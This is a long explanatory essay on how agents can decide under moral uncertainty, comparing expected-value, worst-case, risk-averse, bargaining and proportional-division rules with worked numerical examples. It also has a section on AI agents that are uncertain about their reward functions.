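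MacAskill and Ord also use the choice of scale to help Doug. Absolutists might only rank options, without measuring how much worse a lie is than a death. Doug could then use the Borda rule, under which he should lie. Alternatively, he could assume that utilitarians and absolutists agree on how bad a lie is, rather than on the value of a life. On this scale, saving ten lives by lying is 99 times as good for a utilitarian as the lie is bad, and the lives matter to an absolutist only as a tie-breaker. Doug can divide his credence in utilitarianism between the two scales. If the part on the second scale is more than 1/99 of his credence in absolutism, he should lie. With 1% credence in absolutism, a credence of only about 0.01% in utilitarianism on the second scale is enough.

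This gives Doug the sensible answer, but it relies on a comparison that MacAskill and Ord themselves find less intuitive than the original one.

#### Trimming the extremes

In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Criado and colleagues (2024) define fanaticism mathematically and propose two ways of adding up value that avoid it. In the first, called the highest k-trimmed mean, the agent sorts each option's values from lowest to highest, discards a fixed share at both ends, and averages the rest. In the second, the agent weights the views by credence and uses the median value.

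Suppose the agent in the numerical example discards 10% of its credence at each end. C keeps only half of its support from T3, so it scores 40 × 0.1 / 0.8 = 5. D scores about 6.4, so the agent chooses D. Discarding 6% at each end is enough to move the choice from C to D. Using the median also favors D, which has a median of 6, compared with 2 for B and 0 for C. Half of the agent's credence puts A at 10 and half at 0, so A's median is 5 if the agent takes the midpoint. The stranger's view has no effect under either method, because its tiny share of credence is among the first to be discarded.

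The drawback is that moderate views can also lose their influence. With credences of 51% and 49% in two views, each option's median value is its value on the more credible view, so the agent ends up following My Favourite Theory. If Jane's credence that animal welfare matters is below the trimming threshold, she is again free to order the foie gras. Both methods also need a common scale, so neither solves the problem of comparison. Bargaining between views limits fanaticism differently, by restricting what any one view can obtain.

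### Views that assign no value

An agent may have some credence in nihilism, the view that nothing is better or worse than anything else. If nihilism implies that all options are equally good, it adds the same amount to every option's total and doesn't change their ranking. An agent that reduces its credences in T1, T2 and T3 by a tenth to make room for nihilism will still choose C.

A stricter nihilist would say that options have no value at all, not even equal value. Any credence in this view, however small, leaves one term in the expected-value sum without a number, so the whole sum is undefined. In a 2013 paper, MacAskill called this the infectiousness of nihilism. Views on which many options are incomparable can have the same effect. Someone might think, for example, that no fact settles whether a life devoted to music is better than one devoted to medicine.

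The obvious fix is to leave out any view that doesn't rank the options being compared. This works for nihilism, since an agent that wants to act well gains nothing by considering a view on which it can't act well. It works less well when a view treats only some options as incomparable. Suppose T3 ranks C and D above A and B but treats C and D as incomparable. If the agent ignores T3 when comparing C and D, D wins by 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.8. C loses its only support, even though T3 doesn't rank it below D. If the agent keeps T3 in the comparison, it can't rank C and D.

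### Impossibility results

In *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, Côté (2023) goes much further, arguing that very minimal definitions of a moral theory are enough to make the sum undefined, and that every theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results. A later correction only replaced an incorrect abstract.

The calculation in the numerical example is still well defined, because the example stipulates three views and a shared scale. An agent could make the same stipulation in practice, but it would then need to justify leaving out all the other possible views. Côté's more general conclusion applies to every decision rule, so it gives no reason to prefer sampling or My Favourite Theory.

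*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) gives a narrower result about the weak Pareto principle, which requires an agent to rank X above Y if X is better than Y on every view. The expected-value rule normally satisfies this principle, but the rule can violate it if the agent's credences depend on the option being evaluated.

Their example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. It can save either a stock of insulin, which many diabetics may need, or one unconscious patient. It has 60% credence in act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and 40% in a two-level view, which relies on rules where it has them and on predicted consequences elsewhere. Saving the insulin is worth 1 on the first view and 4 on the second, while saving the patient is worth 0 and 3. Saving the insulin is therefore better on both views,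 and with ordinary credences its expected value is 2.2, compared with 1.2 for saving the patient.

The robot's computer is too weak to predict consequences reliably, so Szabo and Modgil multiply its credence in a view by 0.1 wherever the view's verdict depends on such a prediction, then rescale the credences to add up to 100%. Both verdicts on the insulin depend on predictions, so rescaling returns those credences to 60% and 40%. The two-level verdict on the patient comes from a rule about saving lives, so it keeps its full weight, and the credences for that option become about 13% and 87%. Saving the patient now scores 0.87 × 3 = 2.61 against 2.2, so the robot saves the patient even though this is worse on both views.

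The proof covers a broad class of rules. It applies if context can change the credences for each option to any values, and if an option can win whenever its value on one view is higher than its rival's value on another. In the example, the patient's 3 on the two-level view is higher than the insulin's 1 on act utilitarianism, so a large enough difference in weights reverses the order.

Szabo and Modgil regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, not a defect. The best-known case is admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. Women did better than men within departments but had a lower overall admission rate, because they more often applied to the departments that were hardest to get into.

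The comparison explains the arithmetic, but it doesn't make the robot's choice reasonable. The robot doubts whether people will need the insulin, which is a question of fact. It could allow for this doubt by lowering the expected value of saving the insulin, while keeping a single set of credences in the moral views. With a single set, an option that is better on every view always has the higher sum. The result is therefore a good argument against letting credences vary with the option, but a weak one against adding up value.

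### Using the agent's own desires

Makins proposes to keep the formula but change the numbers. Instead of asking how much value an option has according to a moral view, the agent asks how much it would want that option if it supposed the view to be true. It then maximises expected desirability:

ED(X) = p₁ × d(X given T1) + p₂ × d(X given T2) + …

All the values of d measure the strength of one agent's desires, so they share a scale. They can also reflect the agent's self-interest and other concerns. An agent can apply the method to a view that provides no numbers, such as the Ten Commandments, by considering how much it would want to avoid lying if that view were correct.

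Makins gives the example of a lottery winner with 40% credence in an impartial view and 60% in one that favours close family. On the impartial view, giving the money to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving it to relatives is worth 10. On the family view, the values are 40 and 60. The expected value is therefore 424 for the charity and 40 for the relatives. But suppose the winner imagines that the impartial view is true and finds that the strength of their desires would be only 70 for the charity and 50 for the relatives. If their desires on the family view match its values, the totals become 52 for the charity and 56 for the relatives. Makins thinks that nothing in instrumental rationality, the choice of suitable means to one's ends, requires desires to grow in proportion to the stakes on a view. If so, fanaticism affects only people whose desires are that extreme.

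The philosopher Richard Bradley argues that it makes no sense to compare desires under different suppositions, because a supposition is a standpoint from which someone judges options. Makins replies that people do this all the time, for example when they say they would like to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains.

That reply is plausible, but the proposal doesn't answer the lottery winner's original question. Makins accepts that people may deserve moral criticism for the desires they bring to the calculation. A winner who wants to do right by whichever view is correct is asking how strongly each view should move them, not how strongly it would. To answer that, they still need to know how a gap of 990 on one view compares with a gap of 20 on the other.

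## Guarding against the worst case

An agent can also avoid adding up value and look only at how badly each option could turn out. It then uses its credences only to decide which moral views to consider. Two rules of this kind measure "badly" in different ways:

- **Maximin:** find each option's lowest value on any view, and pick the option whose lowest value is highest.
- **Minimax regret:** find how far each option falls short of the best option on each view. Pick the option whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest.

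| Option | Lowest value | Regret on T1 | Regret on T2 | Regret on T3 | Largest regret | Largest regret, equal ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | **10** | 1 |
| D | **6** | 4 | 4 | 31 | 31 | **0.775** |

Maximin selects D. Minimax regret selects C on the original scale, because C's regret is never more than 10, while D's is 31 if T3 is correct. If the agent first rescales the views to equal ranges, A, B and C all have the largest possible regret, so minimax regret selects D.

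The scale of T3 therefore matters as much here as it did for the expected-value rule. If the agent multiplies all the T3 entries by the same factor, it switches from D to C under minimax regret once C is worth more than about 12.9 on T3. Under the expected-value rule, it switches only at about 31, because that rule weights T3 by its 20% credence. A high-stakes view can therefore determine the choice more easily under minimax regret, even though that rule is meant to be cautious.

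### Comparing levels and comparing differences

Maximin requires the agent to compare levels of value across theories, for example whether 6 on T1 is better than 0 on T2. Minimax regret requires the agent to compare differences in value, for example whether a loss of 10 on T1 is smaller than a loss of 31 on T3.

Maximin and minimax regret respond to different changes in the table. Subtracting 10 from every T1 entry makes A worth 0 on T1, B −8, C −10 and D −4. The gaps between options stay the same, so minimax regret still selects C. But D's lowest value is now −4 and A's is 0, so maximin switches from D to A. Replacing every entry in the original table with its cube root keeps all the levels in the same order, so maximin still selects D. But it shrinks the large gap on T3, and minimax regret switches from C to D.

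Levels are probably harder to compare than differences. Two views can agree on how bad a certain harm is, which helps to compare differences, without agreeing on what counts as zero. A supporter of maximin could set the zero at the point where an option becomes impermissible, but some views have no such point. Minimax regret needs the same comparisons as the expected-value rule, so adopting it doesn't avoid the problem of exchange rates.

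Minimax regret also depends on options the agent will not choose. Suppose a fifth option is worth 35 on T2 and 0 on the other views. Adding it raises C's largest regret to 35 and leaves D's at 31, so the agent switches from C to D. The agent doesn't choose the new option, because its largest regret is 40. Maximin avoids this problem because an option's lowest value doesn't depend on what else is available.

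### A view with a credence of 0.1%

The main objection to both rules is that a view the agent considers almost certainly false can determine the choice. Suppose the agent has 0.1% credence in a fourth view, on which A is worth 0 and the other options are worth −1. Maximin now selects A. The agent gives up an option worth at least 6 on the other three views, which together have 99.9% of its credence, to avoid a loss of one unit on the fourth.

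Unlike in fanaticism, the view can decide the choice without enormous stakes. Under maximin, it only has to give an option a value below the lowest that other options reach. Minimax regret requires higher stakes than maximin. If A is worth 50 on the fourth view and the other options are worth 0, A's maximum regret of 40 is the smallest, so the agent chooses A. In an expected-value calculation, those 50 units would add only 0.05 to A's score.

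#### Leaving views out

The simplest reply is to ignore views whose credence falls below some threshold, such as 1%. The agent then ignores the fourth view, but small changes in credence can matter too much, since a view with no influence at 0.9% could have a veto at 1.1%.

A threshold also brings back the problem of how to count views. If Tracy ignores every view with a credence of 1% or less, she discards all 98 versions of prioritarianism, which together make up 98% of her credence, and considers only utilitarianism.

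Another way to exclude views is to drop those the agent knows to be false, even if it still gives them some credence. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that this won't remove enough views. People may know that a stranger who claims godlike powers is lying, but they don't know that every absolute moral prohibition is mistaken. They also can't rule out every "amplification" of an ordinary view, which ranks the options the same way for the same reasons but treats everything as more important. Baker directs the argument at the expected-value rule, but it is at least as damaging here, because any view that isn't excluded has its full effect, however little credence the agent gives it.

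#### Sets of credences

An agent may be unable to justify a credence of exactly 20% in T3. It could instead consider a set of plausible credences and score each option by its lowest expected value under any of them. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) uses this scoring rule for agents that know what they want but are unsure how their environment will respond.

Suppose the credence in each view in the numerical example could be up to 10 percentage points higher or lower, as long as the three add up to 100%. C does worst when the credence in T3 is 10%, which gives C an expected value of 4. The lowest expected values for the other options are 4 for A, 3 for B and 6.3 for D, so the agent chooses D.

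The size of the set determines how cautious the agent is. If the set contains a single assignment of credences, the agent follows the expected-value rule. If it contains every possible assignment, including those that give one view all the credence, the agent follows maximin. Between these extremes, the agent in the example prefers D to C when the lowest plausible credence in T3 is below about 16%.

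This limits the influence of improbable views much better than maximin does. If the fourth view has a credence between 0 and 0.2%, its objection to D lowers D's score by less than 0.02. But a more extreme view could still determine the choice, because a loss of 10,000 units at a credence of 0.2% counts as a loss of 20. The agent also has to decide which credences are plausible, and that decision can change whether D or C ranks higher.

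#### Weighing risk

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities and risk aversion among the main challenges to expected utility theory. A risk-averse agent can keep precise credences but give more weight to bad results. In Lara Buchak's theory, the agent evaluates an option by starting with its lowest possible value. For each step up to a higher value, the agent adds the size of the step multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that higher value and r is a function that represents the agent's attitude to risk.

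One of Buchak's examples is r(p) = p². A coin toss that pays 10 or nothing is then worth 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 instead of 5. In the numerical example, C is worth 0.2² × 40 = 1.6. D is worth at least 6 and has a 20% chance of being worth 3 more, so it scores 6 + 0.2² × 3 = 6.12. A scores 2.5 and B scores 2. The agent would still prefer D to C with far less risk aversion, such as r(p) = p^1.14.

The expected-value rule, with r(p) = p, and maximin, with r(p) = 0 for every probability below 1, are again the two extremes. With r(p) = p², the fourth view's small objection to D lowers D's score only from 6.12 to about 6.11.

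Baker argues that this approach still faces a dilemma over tiny credences. If r never reduces a small probability to zero, high enough stakes can always offset the reduction. Squaring, for example, turns a credence of one in a million into one in a trillion, so a stranger who wants the agent's wallet must promise 10 trillion units instead of 10 million. If r does reduce small probabilities to zero, the agent must treat a near-certain gain of a penny with a tiny risk of doom as simply a gain of a penny.

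Risk aversion can make threats more effective. If the stranger describes a view on which refusing would be worth −10 million, a one-in-a-million credence in that view lowers the score of refusing by about 20 under r(p) = p², compared with 10 under the expected-value rule. Baker notes that an agent would have to seek risk to escape this version of the problem.

#### A limit on how much value can count

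Baker takes more seriously a proposal to convert choiceworthiness into a utility with upper and lower limits, and then maximise expected utility. In Baker's example, an agent has 99.999% credence in a moderate view, on which one option is worth 10 and the other 5. The agent has the remaining 0.001% credence in a fanatical view, on which the first option is worth 5 and the second 1,000,000. The expected-value rule favours the second option by about 15 to 10. A formula that keeps utility from exceeding 100 reduces the million to 100, and the first option then wins by 9.97 to about 5.

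The limit has a drawback when several views have high stakes. Suppose the agent has 49% credence in a view on which the first option is worth 100,000, and 51% in a view on which the second is worth 10,000. Each option is worth nothing on the other view. The same formula reduces both large values to about 100, so the agent picks the second option by 51 to 49, although ten times as much is at stake on the first view. In the numerical example, the agent still chooses C, because the formula barely changes values as small as 40. The formula guards against extreme claims but doesn't make the agent seek a compromise.

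Baker's other objection concerns an agent that is unsure whether to be risk-averse at all. If infinite value is at stake on an unlikely moral view, the choice is infinitely important under the expected-value rule but matters by only a few units under the cautious rule. An agent that weighed the two rules by these stakes would favour the expected-value rule, even if it found the cautious one more credible. This is a problem for anyone who uses expected value to choose between the rules, but a cautious agent need not do so, since it has already rejected the same reasoning about moral views.

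### How much caution is justified

Any particular amount of risk aversion can seem arbitrary. *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2018) suggests letting the moral views determine the amount. It points out that the ordinary expected-value rule is neutral about the risk of acting on a false view, whatever attitudes to risk those views include. According to a summary by the Paris School of Economics, the rule can therefore fail to be risk-averse even when the agent is certain that the correct moral view is risk-averse.

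This gives caution a basis in the agent's own moral beliefs, but a moral view may not include an attitude to risk. The entries for T1, T2 and T3 don't include one. Even a view that requires caution about medical side effects need not require caution about the possibility that the view itself is false.

Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, challenge worst-case rules more directly. They use Harsanyi's theorem to reject maximin and every other rule for one-off choices that doesn't amount to maximising a weighted sum. Suppose X is worth 10 on one view and 0 on another, while Y is worth 0 on the first and 10 on the second. Both have a lowest value of 0, but a fair coin toss between them is worth 5 on each view, so maximin ranks the toss above both options, which no weighted sum can do.

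A defender could reply that the toss is real insurance, but its benefit exists only before the draw, as with the sampling rule's lottery.

Minimax regret can also favour a lottery, but it sets the probabilities by the stakes instead of the agent's credences. If the agent judges lotteries by their average result on each view, its best choice in the numerical example is a 73% chance of C and a 27% chance of D. The largest expected regret is then about 8.4, compared with 10 for C alone. The sampling rule's lottery has an expected regret of 32 on T3.

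### Agents that are unsure of their goals

Researchers have built artificial agents that face a similar problem because they don't know exactly which reward function their designers have in mind. One early method, inverse reward design, came from Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2017. An agent using it treats the reward function it receives as evidence about the true one. Designers usually adjust a reward function until it produces good behaviour in training, as Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) explain in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. The method therefore assumes that

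P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training).

The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer how probable each possible true reward function is, then plans cautiously given those probabilities. Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot at a site with no flower beds, so the tests can't show whether driving over flowers is good, bad or neutral. If a gain and a loss of the same size are equally likely, a robot that maximises expected reward has no reason to prefer either route, while one that guards against the worst case goes around the flowers.

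#### Combining conflicting evidence

Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied what an agent should do when two sources of evidence conflict. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake. Multiplying the probabilities that the two sources give each reward function works badly if at least one source is confidently wrong, because every reward function then looks very unlikely.

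Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates behaviour that follows one reward function part of the time and the other the rest. It then infers a single reward function that would explain the mixture, and repeats this with different proportions to produce a range of candidates. They proved that pursuing any of these candidates is no worse, by the true reward function, than pursuing the worse of the two originals. This worst-case guarantee is modest, since an agent that picked one of the originals at random would have it too.

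To keep its options open, the agent scores each action by

expected reward − λ × expected loss of ability to pursue the possible reward functions.

The number λ sets how much weight the agent gives to keeping options open. The agent subtracts the penalty only when it chooses its next action, so it can start a plan and stop before a step that would close off something valuable.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in a small simulated kitchen, where an agent could turn flour into either pasta or dough, and dough into either cake or toast. When one source rewarded only toast and the other only cake, the ideal behavior was to make dough and wait. Adding the two reward functions always led the agent to make toast, because the reward for toast was larger. The new method avoided this most reliably, though the agent sometimes did nothing at all.

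The results depended on how far the agent should trust its sources. In another test, one source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. The method still led the agent to make dough, which ruled out pasta. A broader version of the method preserved the flour in case both sources had exaggerated. Such designs make sense when the agent can expect more information. If its uncertainty will never go away, the agent may make the dough and then wait forever.

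*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the same kind of penalty, but the system adjusts λ, and so its level of caution, as it runs instead of keeping it fixed. The method has formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

#### Planning across moral theories

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) apply a rule resembling minimax regret to moral theories. Their system evaluates each action as if in hindsight, from each of its possible outcomes. An outcome counts against an action if it violates a moral theory, another action could have led to an outcome that didn't, and that other action had a lower probability of violating the theory. The system then picks the action with the lowest probability of an outcome that counts against it.

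Under this rule, bad luck is not a reason for regret. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. If the research fails, the company has nothing to regret, because it took the better chance. If it makes the beauty product, it can regret missing the chance to save lives. Unlike ordinary minimax regret, the method accounts for each outcome's probability, but it uses a ranking of theories instead of credences. Kolker and colleagues exclude random plans, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

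#### Recent results on robust planning

The two worst-case rules differ in how much computation they require. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that, for a fixed plan, the total reward is linear in the reward function. An agent can therefore find the worst reward function efficiently if the set of possibilities has a simple shape with flat sides. Minimising the worst regret, by contrast, is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

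In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) compared minimax regret with planning for the average of the possible situations. In three versions of a machine maintenance task with uncertain costs, their minimax method reduced the worst-case regret by 4–8% compared with average planning, from 580 to 555, 220 to 203 and 63.3 to 59.9. In a taxi task where the reliability of passengers was uncertain, it reduced the worst-case regret from 35.4 to 12.5. Guarding against the worst case may therefore make little difference when only costs are uncertain, but the evidence for this comes from just one type of task.

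A limit on regret can also leave room for choice. *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) describes a system that recommends several medical treatments instead of one. Whatever sequence of recommended treatments a doctor and patient choose, the patient's expected loss stays within a set limit under every plausible model. The case study covered about 32 million American adults with more than one admissible treatment for high blood pressure. With a limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days in full health, the system could guarantee a choice of treatments for 93.6% of them. The study dealt with uncertainty about future blood pressure and cholesterol, not about what patients value, but the same approach could identify options acceptable on every moral view.

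Minimax regret may also be useful in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. Training for the best average result often taught the mouse to go to the corner instead, unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the mazes. Methods that concentrated on mazes with high regret worked when the cheese was elsewhere in only 1%. But in a harder task, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly.

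Ignoring probabilities helped here because mazes that were rare in training were common later, so their training frequencies were misleading. A low credence in a moral view, by contrast, is a reason to give the view less weight, because it reflects how likely the agent thinks the view is to be correct.

An agent can also be cautious while maximising expected value. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose true rewards are always between 0 and 1 but which considers a huge loss possible. Once it has consistently received high rewards, it avoids unfamiliar schemes that might lead to that loss, and it hands control to a trusted mentor if its predicted reward falls too low. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent's average performance eventually approaches or exceeds that of its best mentor. The design deliberately uses the sensitivity to unlikely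 disasters that makes the expected-value rule vulnerable to fanaticism.

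## Bargaining and dividing resources between views

Under a worst-case rule, one view can determine the choice even if the agent has very little credence in it. Bargaining rules tie each view's influence to the agent's credence in it and aim for an option that is acceptable on several views. The agent imagines that each view has representatives who negotiate on its behalf, then does what they would agree to.

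### A parliament of moral views

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an imaginary parliament in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* Each moral view has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain for support on issues and then vote. In Bostrom's example, an agent has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates give way on most issues in return for support on the few they consider most important. The agent might then live selfishly, except for donating part of its income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

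In an ordinary vote, delegates with a majority don't need to negotiate. Bostrom and Toby Ord therefore have the delegates believe that each option will win with a probability equal to its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. Newberry and Ord use the same device in their fuller version of the parliament, and call the lottery the delegates expect "proportional chances voting".

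In the numerical example, T1 has 50 delegates, T2 has 30 and T3 has 20. If they all vote for their favourites, they expect the sampling rule's lottery, which is worth 5.6 on T1, 3 on T2 and 8 on T3. D is better than this lottery on every view, so the delegates agree on D and it wins with 100 votes. If the delegates knew the real procedure, T1's could insist on A, and the others could at best force a tie.

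Kira's parliament has 60 delegates who oppose the pork pie and 10 who strongly oppose the linguine, but none who strongly oppose the lentil curry. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, which is neither the best dish according to the view she finds most credible nor the dish most likely to be permissible. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, because they don't specify how the delegates reach a deal.

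The delegates' false belief can seem ad hoc, because members of a real parliament would eventually notice that unpopular options never win. Newberry and Ord reply that these delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't know. That makes the device coherent, but it doesn't explain why an agent should follow a deal that depends on deception. Kaczmarek and colleagues offer a better defence of a similar device. They argue that a rule for moral uncertainty is supposed to recommend a definite plan, and a lottery doesn't do that. This defence works best when the delegates find a compromise. If D were unavailable, A would win with 50 votes, and T2 and T3 would get nothing from taking part.

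Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament can reach compromises that the expected-value rule can't, but this advantage is narrower than it first appears. Suppose one option is worth 10 on one view and 0 on another, a second option is the reverse, and a compromise is worth 4 on each. Whatever weights the agent gives the views, one of the first two options has a higher weighted sum than the compromise. If the two views have equal numbers of delegates, the lottery they expect is worth an average of 5 on each view. Delegates who judge a lottery by its average result would therefore reject the compromise too, and would accept it only if they disliked risk.

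### The Nash bargaining solution

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the negotiation precise by leaving out the voting and using a formula from the mathematician John Nash. It starts from a disagreement point, which is the result each view would get if bargaining failed. If dᵢ is that result on view i, uᵢ(x) is the value of option x on the view, and pᵢ is the agent's credence in it, the agent maximises

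N(x) = (u₁(x) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ)^pₙ

It considers only options that are at least as good as the disagreement point on every view.

In 1950, Nash proved that, for parties of equal power, maximising the product of the gains is the only method that meets four conditions:

- Changing the unit or zero of one party's scale doesn't change the result.
- No available alternative is better for one party and no worse for the rest.
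- Parties in identical positions get identical results.
- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen makes no difference.

The credences in the exponents adapt the method to parties of unequal power.

The agent doesn't need to compare values across views. Multiplying every T3 entry by a thousand multiplies N by 1,000^0.2, or about 4, for every option, so the ranking stays the same. Splitting T1 into two identical halves also leaves N unchanged, because x^0.25 × x^0.25 = x^0.5.

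Suppose that the sampling rule's lottery is the disagreement point. The gains in the numerical example are then as follows.

| Option | Gain on T1 | Gain on T2 | Gain on T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4 | −3 | −8 |
| B | −3.6 | 7 | −8 |
| C | −5.6 | −3 | 32 |
| D | 0.4 | 3 | 1 |

D is the only one of the four that benefits every view, so an agent that must pick one of them outright picks D.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also allow the agent to choose lotteries, so bargaining doesn't always remove chance from the decision. Here the lottery with the highest product gives a 76% chance of D, an 18% chance of A and a 6% chance of C, and is worth about 6.4 on T1, 4.6 on T2 and 9.2 on T3. T1 has half of the agent's credence but gains only 0.4 from D alone, so trading some of T2's gain for a larger gain on T1 raises the product.

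Bargaining sometimes gives the same answer as the sampling rule. If there are two options, each best on one of two views, and the disagreement point gives both views their worst result, the agent should choose each option with a probability equal to the agent's credence in the view that favours it. This is the same calculation that produced the sampling rule from a geometric mean.

### What happens if there is no deal

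When people bargain, the disagreement point is a prediction about what will happen if the talks fail. Bargaining between moral views is imaginary, so there is no such outcome to predict, and the agent has to choose the disagreement point. Apart from the random draw, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest using the value each view gives its worst available option, or the result of doing nothing.

The choice of starting point matters a great deal. In the numerical example, the lowest value on every view is 0. From that starting point, D has the highest product even when lotteries are available. But if doing nothing means carrying on with A, T1's representatives refuse every deal, because every other option is worse than A on T1, and the agent stays with A. In general, a party with little to lose if bargaining fails is in a strong position.

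An unlikely view can benefit from this too. Suppose an agent has 99% credence in one view and 1% in another, and each view prefers a different option by one unit. Suppose also that failing to agree would be 200 units worse than either option on the likely view, but no worse than the likely view's preferred option on the unlikely view. The formula then selects the option the unlikely view prefers. The Nash solution is therefore vulnerable to fanaticism, though the cause is a disagreement point that is bad for the likely view rather than a claim of enormous stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it unclear how often real cases would meet this condition.

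Using the lowest values also lets irrelevant options affect the result. Suppose a fifth option is worth −90 on T1 and 0 on the other views. The starting point on T1 falls to −90, so all the original options count as large gains on that view, and the formula selects a lottery with roughly a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of C instead of D. The agent can prevent this by ignoring any option that is worse than another on some view and better on none. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt favour this fix, but they point out that an agent maximising normalised expected value can use it too.

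### One choice or a lifetime of choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's main objection concerns where one decision ends and the next begins. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a budget to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between a utilitarian view and a common-sense view. The utilitarian view slightly favours killing one, but puts far more weight on reducing extinction risk. The common-sense view slightly favours helping homeless people, but puts far more weight on not killing. The values below are listed with the utilitarian view first and the common-sense view second.

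| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each choice separately and starts from the lowest values, she should toss a fair coin for each. Each of the four combinations then has a 25% chance, and the average result is 0 on both views. If she bargains over both choices together, she follows each view on the choice where it has more at stake, so she lets two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. This combination is worth 9 on both views.

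The expected-value rule gives the same answer whether Jenny decides the two matters together or separately, as long as they don't affect each other and the scale stays fixed. Under bargaining, she has to decide how much to put on the agenda. The same question arises for Newberry and Ord's parliament, which could meet about one dinner, about dinners in general, or once to plan a whole life. A larger agenda leaves more room for compromise, but nobody can work out a complete plan for the rest of their life. Newberry and Ord recommend convening the parliament when it seems intuitively appropriate, such as for decisions with serious moral stakes and fairly clear options.

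Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a more definite rule, that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can settle both her questions at once, so she should bargain over the four combinations. She can't decide now on a plan for every situation she will ever face, so she doesn't need to consider a lifetime of choices. This gives the right answer in her case, but it makes the result depend on timing. If she learned about the donation only after deciding whether to kill, she would again have to make that decision by tossing a coin.

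In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of the expected-value rule. Apart from Jenny's problem, they objected that if each view values every pound given to its cause equally, the Nash formula treats splitting a donation between two causes as no better than tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole sum. People who want to split their donations rarely feel that a coin toss would do as well. In the 2024 article, however, they call it an open question which approach is better.

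### Dividing resources in proportion to credence

A donor with 60% credence in a view that favours deworming pills and 40% in one that favours soup kitchens could divide the money 60–40. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* builds a rule around this response. Each view has an imaginary representative who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in the view. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues, who include Lloyd, develop the idea into Moral Marketplace Theory. They still use a Nash product to settle deals, but the disagreement point is now the outcome in which each representative spends their share on their favourite cause.

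The expected-value rule rarely supports such a split. Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that each of the donor's views considers its favourite cause five times as valuable per dollar as the other. If the donor gives d% of the money to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is

0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d.

On the shared scale, the proportional split scores 308 and giving everything to deworming scores 340. A donor who accepts that scale loses 32 units by splitting, and needs a reason to think the split is worth the loss.

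In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) argues that the wish to diversify is strong and widespread, and that a good account of moral uncertainty should make sense of it. The grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, for example, has divided its money between different "worldviews". Part of this wish may come from diminishing returns rather than moral uncertainty. If the first million pounds given to a cause achieves more than the tenth, even a donor who is certain of a single moral view may have reason to fund several causes.

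#### Trades between the owners

A plain proportional split can be wasteful. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor evenly divided between total utilitarianism, which favours a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong and which favours contraception. If f, c and m are the shares that go to fertility, contraception and malaria prevention, the values are:

- Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
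- Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

If each representative funds their own favourite programme, the two programmes cancel out and the result is worth 0 on both views. If both fund malaria prevention, the result is worth 3 on both views, so they sign a contract to do that.

Plant points out that a deal may fail when one side has much more money. If one side has £1,000 and the other has £1, the richer side may prefer to fund its favourite programme and accept slight opposition. With the values above, though, both sides would still gain from a partial deal in which each moves £1 to malaria prevention, because those two payments would otherwise cancel out.

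Representatives can also trade over time. In one of Lloyd's examples, an agent evenly split between two views has 100 units of money to spend now and 100 later. The first view gives most weight to a project available only now, and the second to a project available only later. If each representative spends half of the money on each occasion, the result is worth 750 on both views. If the first view's representative controls all the money now and the second's controls it all later, the result is worth 1,100 on both.

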